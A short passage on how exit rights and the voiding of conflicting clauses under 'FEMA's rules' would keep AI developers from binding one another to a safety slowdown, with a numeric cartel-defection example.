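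FEMA's rules also let any participant leave by written notice, and they void any clause that conflicts with them, so developers probably could not lock one another into a slowdown. This helps protect against a cartel because a firm can gain by leaving. In the example, if the other three firms kept to their share of the restricted output, a firm that left could sell about 28 units and earn 791 instead of 506. But the same right would let one developer end a safety delay for everybody by releasing its model early.
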